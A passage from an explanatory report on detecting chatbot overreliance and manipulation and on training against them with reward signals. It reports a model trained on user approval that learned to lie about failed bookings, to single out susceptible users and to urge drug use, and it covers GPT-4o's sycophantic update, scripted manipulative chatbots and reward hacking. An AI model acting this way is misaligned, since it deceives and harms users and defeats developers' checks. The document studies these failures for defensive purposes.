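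If a needless reminder to go to bed does a tenth as much harm as missing a dependent user, the reminder is worth showing whenever the probability that the user is dependent is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If wrongly closing someone's account does as much harm as missing a dependent user, that probability has to be above 50 per cent to justify closing the account. When a language model gives a score such as "7 out of 10", the developer also has to check how often messages with that score are real cases, because the score is not a probability.

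Finally, the developer combines flags on messages into flags on conversations, and those into flags on users. Exploitation is a recurring pattern, so the result for users matters most, but the two studies below tested their detectors only on single messages.

### Fourteen signs of overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each of the 14 overreliance behaviours in their taxonomy. Each detector classified one message at a time, with up to five messages before and five after as context. They prompted three openly available models (Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7) instead of training detectors, and ran the models themselves so that no outside company received the donated conversations.

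They tried each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with three kinds of prompt: one without examples, one with seven random examples, and one with seven examples on which the human annotators agreed most. They also took a majority vote of the three models. This made 24 configurations for each behaviour.

The main measure was F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

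F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers called a detector satisfactory if its F1 for messages with the behaviour was at least 0.70 and the average of that score and its F1 for messages without the behaviour was at least 0.80. They set these thresholds themselves because they knew of no benchmark for the task. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had a satisfactory detector in at least one configuration. The table gives the best score any single model achieved.

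| What the user does | Transcripts containing it | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 0.70 |
| Shares details of their private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusts the AI's personal advice | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on the AI for emotional support | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets the AI judge emotional matters | 13 | 0.93 |
| Takes on emotions from the AI | 9 | 0.91 |
| Gets upset when the AI steps out of its role | 8 | 0.77 |
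| Feels hurt after a conflict with the AI | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calls the AI uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feels less need for other people | 5 | 0 |
| Feels less alone because of the AI | 4 | 1.00 |
| Makes the AI part of their identity | 3 | 0.85 |
| Fears losing the AI | 2 | 0.96 |
| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 0 |

For the behaviour about identity, the paper reports a higher score of 0.91 from a majority vote. However, all its figures for that vote are identical to those for another behaviour, which may be a copying error.

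The perfect score for detecting messages about feeling less alone is based on very few examples. The behaviour occurred seven times in the collection, and every model found all, half or none of the test cases, which suggests there may have been only two. The published figures for calling the AI irreplaceable are consistent with a test containing 12 real cases. If there were 12, the difference between the best score of 0.96 and the next best of 0.91 is a single message.

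The two failures matter because Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance partly by compulsion and exclusivity, and the detectors missed every case in which a user kept returning despite trying to stop or felt less need for other people. The collection contained only one case of the first and five of the second, too few to show whether a detector could learn to find them. The researchers suggest that usage records may capture compulsive use better than text does. For example, someone who opens the app at three every morning may never mention it in a conversation.

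Treating the AI as a companion was the most common of the 12 behaviours and the hardest to detect. The best detector found 79 per cent of the cases, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. Affection for a chatbot can look much like ordinary friendliness. Nguyen and colleagues consider such affection weak evidence of risk unless it recurs alongside signs such as dependence or distress.

### Picking the winner afterwards

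The count of 12 comes from choosing the best of the 24 configurations separately for each behaviour. In the full results, no single configuration was satisfactory for more than 10 of the 14 behaviours.

A company could use a different configuration for each behaviour, but the researchers picked the best configurations using the same messages they scored them on, which favours lucky ones. Suppose that 24 configurations would each find 75 per cent of cases in the long run, and that the test contains 12 cases. Each configuration has about a 16 per cent chance of finding at least 11. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 24 does so is about 98 per cent. A researcher who reported only that configuration's result would report recall above 90 per cent.

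The real configurations share models and probably misread many of the same messages, so their scores are likely to be less inflated than this. Choosing the configuration on one group of users and scoring it on another would remove the inflation. But the data would be hard to split this way, because five transcripts contained 61 per cent of the messages with a sign of overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues present the test as a feasibility study.

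They also tested each detector on a set with one real case for every four other messages, to compare common and rare behaviours fairly. Real cases are much rarer in actual conversations. For example, users depended on the AI for emotional support in about 1.4 per cent of their messages. The best detector for this behaviour had a precision of 79 per cent in the test, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the other messages. With the same error rates, its precision in the full collection would be about 18 per cent.

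The true figure could be higher, because half of the other messages in the test were chosen to be difficult and showed a different sign of overreliance. If all the false alarms came from those messages, precision in the full collection would be about 56 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating their precision figures as estimates of precision in real use.

### One conversation in a thousand

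Suppose an exploitative pattern occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999. Its precision is about 8 per cent, so a person checking the flags would read about 11 harmless conversations for every real case.

Requiring the pattern to recur helps a great deal. Imagine 100,000 users with 20 conversations each. The pattern appears in 30 per cent of the conversations of 100 users and never appears in anyone else's. For an affected user, the chance that the detector flags a given conversation is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 27.7 per cent. If q is the chance of a flag on one conversation and the errors are independent, the chance of at least three flags in 20 is

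1 − (1 − q)^20 − 20q(1 − q)^19 − 190q²(1 − q)^18

| | Affected users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100 | 99,900 |
| Chance of a flag on one conversation | 27.7% | 1% |
| Chance of at least three flags in 20 | 94% | 0.1% |
| Users with at least three flags | 94 | 100 |

The rule catches 94 per cent of the affected users, with a precision of about 48 per cent. Only 3 in 10,000 conversations in this population show the pattern, so a single flag would be right less than 3 per cent of the time.

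A detector may misread some users every time, such as a novelist drafting a story about a woman in love with a machine, and its errors on his conversations are then not independent. If 1 in 1,000 of the other users is like him, they add another 100 false flags and precision falls to about 32 per cent. If 1 in 100 is like him, it falls to about 8 per cent. Raising the threshold to ten flags makes things worse, because the detector still flags every novelist but catches only about 3 per cent of the affected users. Having someone read a few of the flagged conversations, or asking users whether they are writing fiction, would be more useful.

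False flags also add up for heavy users, as they do in long conversations. Someone with 200 harmless conversations has about a 32 per cent chance of getting at least three false flags, so a company should count flags over a fixed number of conversations.

### Warnings during a conversation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector can protect people while they talk to a chatbot. They had 150 US adults plan a week in Paris and research a presentation on social media using a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user in 10 of its 28 turns. It might flatter the user, claim to remember the smell of bread, or praise a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

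A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked each exchange for five kinds of manipulation. In two of the study's five groups, when the model found one, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected kind and invited the user to think again. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each group.

| Condition | Manipulative suggestions that users followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
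| A briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Half of the people with no help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who could dismiss the warnings. Only the group with dismissible warnings differed significantly from the group with no help after a correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.004). Warnings that required a written answer had no detectable benefit. But the difference between the two kinds of warning could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), so the study doesn't show that requiring an answer makes a warning less effective.

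Participants could click a small flag on any message they found manipulative, and the researchers had planned to use these flags as their main outcome. Eighty per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and no intervention detectably changed this. The dismissible warnings therefore affected what people chose but did not measurably improve their ability to spot manipulation.

In the turns that tested flattery, the chatbot complimented the user and then made a suggestion, which users accepted 77 per cent of the time. The suggestions may have been good, so accepting one was not necessarily a mistake. The warnings might have made people more careful, or just more suspicious of everything the chatbot suggested. Comparing the choices each group made after ordinary turns would help to distinguish these explanations. Nobody paid for a hotel, so people may also have been less careful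 than they would be with their own money.

### When the script is wrong

The researchers chose their classifier from nine candidates by comparing each one's classifications with the script. It matched the script on 92 per cent of turns in that comparison, but only about 80 per cent during the experiment. In the two groups that saw warnings, the dog barked a warning about 13 times in 28 turns, and about 3 in 10 of these warnings came on turns with no scripted manipulation.

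Some of these disagreements may be errors in the script, because GPT-4o generated its own wording and could fail to manipulate someone when told to, or do so without being told. To check this, the two lead authors each read 150 turns without knowing which were scripted as manipulative. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 that were (88 per cent), but both found it in only 40. A classifier that did not flag one of the unconfirmed turns may have been right.

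However, unplanned manipulation explains few of the false alarms. Each author found it in only 2 of the 99 turns that were meant to be neutral. At that rate, less than one of the 18 neutral turns each participant saw would contain manipulation, but the dog barked at about four.

More than a third of the turns in this experiment were scripted as manipulative, which makes a classifier's precision much higher than it would be in most conversations. If 1 reply in 100 were manipulative and the classifier made errors at the same rates, the dog would bark at every fourth or fifth reply, and only about 4 per cent of its barks would be correct. Research on computer security has found that people get used to repeated warnings, so they would probably soon ignore the barking.

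### What a flag sets off

The chatbot can also change its behaviour in response to a flag. Nguyen and colleagues propose responses that match the behaviour detected. If a user keeps asking the chatbot to judge her feelings, it might first ask what she thinks. If she describes it as the only one who understands her, it might encourage her to consider other sources of support. Nobody has yet shown in a trial that these responses reduce overreliance.

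The researchers argue that more intrusive responses should require more evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a drastic one. The threshold formula leads to the same conclusion, because a false alarm does more harm when the response is more intrusive. A precision of 48 per cent may be good enough for asking someone's opinion, but it is far too low for contacting their family.

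Some models can respond to a user's misconduct by ending the conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two models this ability in its consumer apps, as it explained in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). It did so mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could.

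Anthropic describes no separate detector and leaves the decision to end a conversation to Claude. The model may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often Claude ends conversations or how often it does so wrongly. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes an attempt to provoke the model into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting. One attempt can't show whether the model was missing abuse or correctly reserving the feature for worse cases.

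When an AI system ends a conversation, the user can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This limits the harm from a mistaken ending, but a determined manipulator is barely hindered. A man who invents one emergency a week might never cause the system to end a conversation, because he doesn't need to persist in any one of them. To catch him, a company would have to link his conversations and recognise coercion reliably, which is difficult when the two detectors in the audit of LMSYS conversations flagged few of the same messages.

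### A legal duty to look for risks

Since 15 July 2026, China has legally required providers of human-like AI services to look for risks to their users. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the rules on 10 April, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that sustain an emotional interaction with users. Just Security reports that ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt.

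Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify and respond to security risks that users face, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Whether providers must detect emotional dependence depends on whether it counts as such a risk. A 2026 commentary from Fudan University, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, names emotional dependence among the problems that have grown with these services. Regulators may therefore expect providers to look for it, though this is an inference from the background to the rules.

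How a regulator enforces such a duty will affect the threshold. If the regulator penalises a provider only for missed cases, the provider has a reason to flag many more harmless users.

### Drift and language

A detector can become less accurate over time because users and chatbots change. In the donated ChatGPT histories, the share of turns in which ChatGPT presented itself as a person roughly doubled after mid-2024. A detector tested on the earlier conversations might have raised many more false alarms on the later ones.

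A small rise in the false-positive rate can greatly reduce precision. If the rate in the example with 100,000 users rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the number of unaffected users with at least three flags would rise from 100 to about 700, and precision would fall from 48 to about 12 per cent.

A company could notice this by having people check a random sample of flagged users every month. A sample of 100 would estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to find. Only about 6 of the 99,800 unflagged users in the original example are affected, so coders would have to read the histories of about 18,000 unflagged users to expect to find one. Companies could instead add simulated conversations that contain the pattern and count how many the detector catches, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

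Both detectors were tested on English conversations, so their scores are a poor guide to how well providers in China could detect dependence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that flattery and claims to have feelings depend partly on tone, and that what sounds like manipulative praise in American English may be ordinary politeness elsewhere. If a detector wrongly labelled a polite style as sycophancy, it would misclassify the same people's conversations every time, as it did with the novelist. Companies should measure precision and recall separately for each language.

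### The cost of watching

A false positive can harm users if it leads a chatbot to interrupt or discourage a relationship they find supportive. Nguyen and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who have few other sources of support. A codebook for overreliance also contains assumptions about how people should seek comfort. Nguyen and colleagues recommend involving users in decisions about thresholds.

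Detecting patterns over weeks or months also means linking one person's conversations, which raises a privacy problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 per cent of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They want monitors to run on users' own devices, but their prototype sent the text to a classifier that the researchers hosted.

In their experiment, people who trusted AI more also followed more of the manipulative suggestions (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (−0.33). The researchers measured trust after the conversations, which may have affected it. Even so, a company that monitored many conversations might learn which users are easiest to influence, and could use that to protect them or to sell them more.

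## Using the labels as a reward signal

A company that can detect exploitative replies could also train its chatbot to stop writing them, by adding the labels to the signals it already uses in training. One of those signals is people's approval, which can encourage exploitation.

### From approval to reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using judgments of its replies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a common way of doing this. People see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a preference model, to give each reply a score that predicts these choices:

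probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A scores one point higher, and 88 per cent if A scores two points higher.

The score then serves as the reward signal, the number that training pushes the chatbot to increase. In one widely used method, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, and the training program compares each reply with the group:

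advantage = reward of the reply − average reward of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four replies have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the last reply has an advantage of 0.4. If it scored high because it flattered the user, training will make the chatbot slightly more likely to flatter. Over thousands of messages, training can reinforce any habit that raises the score, whether or not the people who made the choices would approve of it.

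Companies can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. These ratings cost nothing to collect, but users usually give them before they know what a reply will lead to. The woman whose companion begs her not to go to bed may well give the plea a thumbs-up at midnight. Nobody asks her to rate it again the next morning, so the reward reflects her enjoyment but not her lost sleep.

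### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues tested whether users approve of risky conversations by comparing ratings in the marked Claude conversations they had used to study trends. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This pattern held for all three kinds of potential (distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions) and was similar across subjects.

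In conversations that showed signs of actual harm, ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because users who still held the belief didn't realize anything was wrong.

The low ratings for harmful actions are partly due to how the researchers identified these cases. They were bound to find many unhappy users because regret was one of the signs they looked for. So the result doesn't show that most people who act on a chatbot's advice regret it.

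Users also rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated a different reply at the crucial moment. Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and are more likely to rate very good or very bad conversations. Still, we would expect lower ratings if users had noticed and disliked the risky behaviour.

### What a preference model rewards

A developer can train a preference model on more careful judgments than those users make in the middle of a conversation. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept 360 that had proved especially likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment.

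The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies to the same message and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N imitates stronger training. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are disempowering and N = 8. If the preference model always scored disempowering replies below others, it would select a disempowering reply only when all eight were disempowering, which would happen about 0.4 per cent of the time. If it always scored them above others, it would select one 99.6 per cent of the time. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the share would stay at 50 per cent.

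Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Selecting replies by its scores didn't much change the share that were disempowering. The model didn't clearly lean the way users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably penalise disempowerment either. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test doesn't show how often this matters in ordinary use.

In one of the published examples, a user with a report due says it is one in the afternoon, he hasn't eaten, and he wants the AI to "just decide" for him. One reply, which scored 0.838, tells him to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other, which scored −0.139, gives similar advice but leaves the decision to him. If these scores follow the formula above, about 73 per cent of people would prefer the first reply.

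Opus had classed the first reply as disempowering, but many readers would agree with the preference model's choice, since a hungry man who asks for a plan is probably better off with one. The researchers found that Opus sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on these labels might learn to add the phrase without changing anything else.

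### Training on simulated approval

An early experiment showed that training directly on users' approval can make exploitative behaviour much worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's small Llama-3-8B model on ratings from simulated users and reported the results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They had posted a first version in November 2024 as *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

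The simulated users discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, sought advice about risky actions or talked about politics. After each round, the researchers took the conversations with the best and worst ratings, trained the model to reply more like the best and less like the worst, and started another round with the updated model.

The model learned to manipulate and deceive. It learned to tell users their table was reserved when the booking system had failed, because they would not find out until later. It also learned to talk people out of bookings it could not make. It told a chef who had recovered from heroin addiction that a small dose would help him through an important evening.

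In some runs, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from the context and treat almost everyone else properly, a pattern that training favours.

| | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Approval from other users (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Harmful encouragement | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Giving everyone sound advice earns an average approval of 0.792, while encouraging everyone earns only 0.116. Encouraging the susceptible users and advising the rest earns 0.802. That is only 0.01 more than advising everyone, but training can still produce this strategy. A company that looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement.

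Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having a language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the trained model then learned subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

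The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial systems. The model was small by today's standards. The researchers designed the simulated users to be easy to influence, but they argue that at least a small minority of real users would give similar ratings. This is plausible given how Claude's users rated risky conversations.

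### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nearly six months after the first version of that paper appeared, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

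OpenAI does not give the weights of its signals, but an example with made-up numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a plain reply 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, while users' ratings score the plain reply 0.50 and the flattering one 0.80.

| Weight on users' ratings | Plain reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

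If two changes each raised the influence of users' ratings by 0.2, each would pass when tested separately, but together they would make flattery the better strategy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The company had no required pre-launch test for sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but that trial relied on kinds of evidence, including thumbs ratings, that can favour an agreeable model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

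The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes part of the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good.

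OpenAI's account is the best public evidence that training a widely used model on user approval can push it in a harmful direction. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The account also doesn't establish that any user was harmed.

### Subtracting a penalty

The obvious remedy is to keep approval in the reward but subtract a penalty for replies that a classifier identifies as exploitative:

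reward = approval − weight × classifier score

Suppose the weight is 1 and the chatbot can give three replies to a lonely user who asks whether she should cancel dinner with a friend. One flatters her, one answers plainly, and one plays on her loneliness in a way the classifier does not detect.

| Reply | Approval | Classifier score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
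| Plain | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Exploitative, but missed | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The penalty lowers the flattering reply's score from the highest of the three to below the plain reply's, as the developer intended. But the exploitative reply that the classifier misses then scores highest.

A larger weight would not help, because the plain and missed replies have the same classifier score. Any weight lowers their rewards equally, so the missed reply stays 0.18 ahead. The weight matters only for behaviour that the classifier can detect. In this example, any weight above 0.8 gives the plain reply a higher reward than the flattering one.

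Raising the weight also makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose a kind reply that would help the user has an approval of 0.75 but a classifier score of 0.25, because it resembles flattery. At a weight of 1, its reward is 0.50, which is lower than the plain reply's. Training would then make the chatbot colder towards people who need comfort, and the resulting drop in classifier scores would look like progress.

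A penalty on single replies also can't capture repetition. A developer could base the penalty on how often an appeal recurs for the same user, but would then need to link that user's conversations.

### Checking the classifier after training

Training changes the replies that the classifier has to judge. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 replies are exploitative before training, and the classifier catches 90 of them. Training eliminates the kinds of exploitative reply that the classifier catches, but the kinds it misses rise from 10 to 150 in every 10,000. The classifier now catches none, so exploitation appears to the company to have disappeared, although it has risen by half.

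Testing the classifier again on the original labels would not reveal this. Those labels describe the old model's replies, and the classifier would still catch 90 per cent of the exploitative ones. The developer needs a set of labels, held out of training, for the new model's replies. People should make at least some of these labels, since a second language model may miss the same exploitative replies as the classifier.

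The people checking also have to read replies the classifier did not flag. In the example above, a random sample of 200 replies would contain at least one exploitative reply about 95 per cent of the time. Reading unflagged replies with unusually high rewards might find problems sooner, because training reinforces those replies most. However, a company can't use that selection to estimate how common a problem is, so it would also need the random sample.

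The developer can then add the missed cases to the classifier's training data. If retraining raised the score of the missed reply in the table from 0.05 to 0.30, that reply's reward would fall to 0.48, below the plain reply's. But the chatbot may then learn another kind of reply that the classifier misses, so the developer has to repeat the process. The developer should also keep the final check separate from the choice of which version to release, because a company that trains twenty versions and releases the one that does best on the human labels has partly selected for whatever those labels miss.

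### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Sword Health, tested a way of updating penalties while training continues. They trained a language model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a preference model based on the judgments of clinical psychologists. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the preference model seemed to reward, and could add a rule against one of them. A third model checked every reply against the current rules, and each rule a reply broke cost it 0.5 points:

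reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of rules broken

They compared this method with training on the preference score alone, and measured the quality of the replies with MindEval, a separate test of conversations about mental health.

| Training method | Best MindEval score | MindEval score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |

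When the preference score was the only reward, quality fell late in training even though the score kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. The same thing happened with changing penalties until a rule covered that opening specifically.

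In the main results, the same language model proposed the penalties and scored the test replies, which could have favoured the new method. But the method also did better when a different model scored the replies.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the preference model. They started with about 30,000 pairs of replies, added about 15,000 that showed the habits they had discovered, and retrained the model. They then trained the counsellor again. Quality still rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new. This suggests that one round of retraining would not make a classifier for exploitation safe to train against, although they retrained a preference model, not a classifier.

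In another test, the researchers trained a model on conversations with a simulated patient in which the counsellor wrote up to four replies. Reward hacking still occurred. Each broken rule counted only once per conversation, even if several replies broke it. A companion that begged a user to stay four times would therefore get the same penalty as one that begged once, so training against exploitation would need to count violations differently.

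These penalties targeted habits such as asking several questions at once, not manipulation or dependence. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have trained a chatbot directly on labels for manipulation or dependence, though the literature is growing quickly and one may exist. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) comes fairly close, because its reward subtracts large penalties for safety failures that the training process detects. It also penalises long interviews, with a deduction that starts at 30 turns by the AI clinician and peaks at 40, whereas a companion app that trained on time spent would reward longer conversations.

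One reason for the gap may be that classifiers for manipulation are still unreliable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that shows users which manipulative tactics a chatbot is using. The interface had to take the tactics from the chatbot's own plan, because the classifier built to detect them from text had a kappa below 0.11, barely better than chance. A reward signal based on such a classifier would penalize replies almost at random.

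### Rewarding later outcomes

Sharma and colleagues suggest investigating ways to train on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. A company could ask people a month later whether they were glad they had followed a chatbot's advice, or measure whether they were sleeping well and seeing their friends. For some tasks, a short wait would be enough. The user who was told about an imaginary restaurant booking would give a very different rating after arriving to find no table.

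Many outcomes take much longer to appear. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the sycophancy episode, or about one every ten weeks. If it had measured outcomes after three months, many of the results would have been about a model it had already replaced. A developer could avoid the delay by having a language model predict what would happen and rating the reply based on that prediction, but the reward would then depend on how well the model predicts people's lives.

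Even if a company knows that someone became lonelier, it doesn't know which replies were responsible. A person who has two conversations a day, with ten replies in each, reads 600 replies in a month. The simplest approach gives every reply the same reward, so training would reinforce or discourage hundreds of irrelevant replies along with the few that mattered.

A company could use monthly outcomes to choose between whole versions of a chatbot long before it could use them to reward individual replies. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 400 people per version to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in their wellbeing. It would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the effect of a single reply that changed wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations.

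Missing survey answers can also make the reward favour a chatbot that drives away the people it harms. Suppose a chatbot harms 200 of its 1,000 users. Most of the harmed users delete the app, and only 10 per cent of them answer the survey a month later, compared with half of the others. The company receives 20 answers from harmed users and 400 from the rest, so it estimates that under 5 per cent of users were harmed, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

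A later rating can still be wrong. Many of Claude's users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs continued to approve of the conversation, and some might approve just as strongly a month later. A chatbot might also learn to influence the later rating. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users acted on the chatbot's advice before giving further feedback, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful actions when these led to better ratings. Measures that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as records of sleep or spending, would be harder to influence this way but would require much more intrusive data.

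### Labels of what users do

Training with a reward changes the chatbot's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can't train users in this way, so labels of their conduct can only train how the chatbot responds to it. A company could warn or suspend a user who keeps coercing its assistant, but the effect would depend on whether people understand and accept the company's rules.

Coercion labels would still be useful for filtering training data. A user who invents an emergency to get a forbidden answer will probably give that answer a thumbs-up, and may give a refusal a thumbs-down. A company that trains on these ratings teaches its next model to give in. Williams and colleagues also point out that some users may deliberately give misleading ratings to encourage harmful behaviour. Removing the ratings from conversations labelled as coercive would reduce both problems, if the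 classifier could find those conversations.

However, removing the conversations would also remove examples that could teach the chatbot to resist pressure. The developer could instead keep the messages, ignore the user's rating, and have trained coders judge the reply. The coders would score a reply high if it kept to the rule without insulting the user, and low if it gave in to pressure.

This training would also need conversations with honest users. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot about an emergency and 10 of them are lying. If the reward counted only how the chatbot treated the liars, a chatbot that refused everyone would get a perfect score while failing 90 people who needed help. The developer should include real emergencies that resemble the invented ones, and reward useful help in those cases. Sometimes the same reply will suit both groups. If someone claims to need a dangerous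 chemical recipe because a child has swallowed something, the chatbot can explain how to reach a poison centre and what to tell the staff, without giving the recipe.
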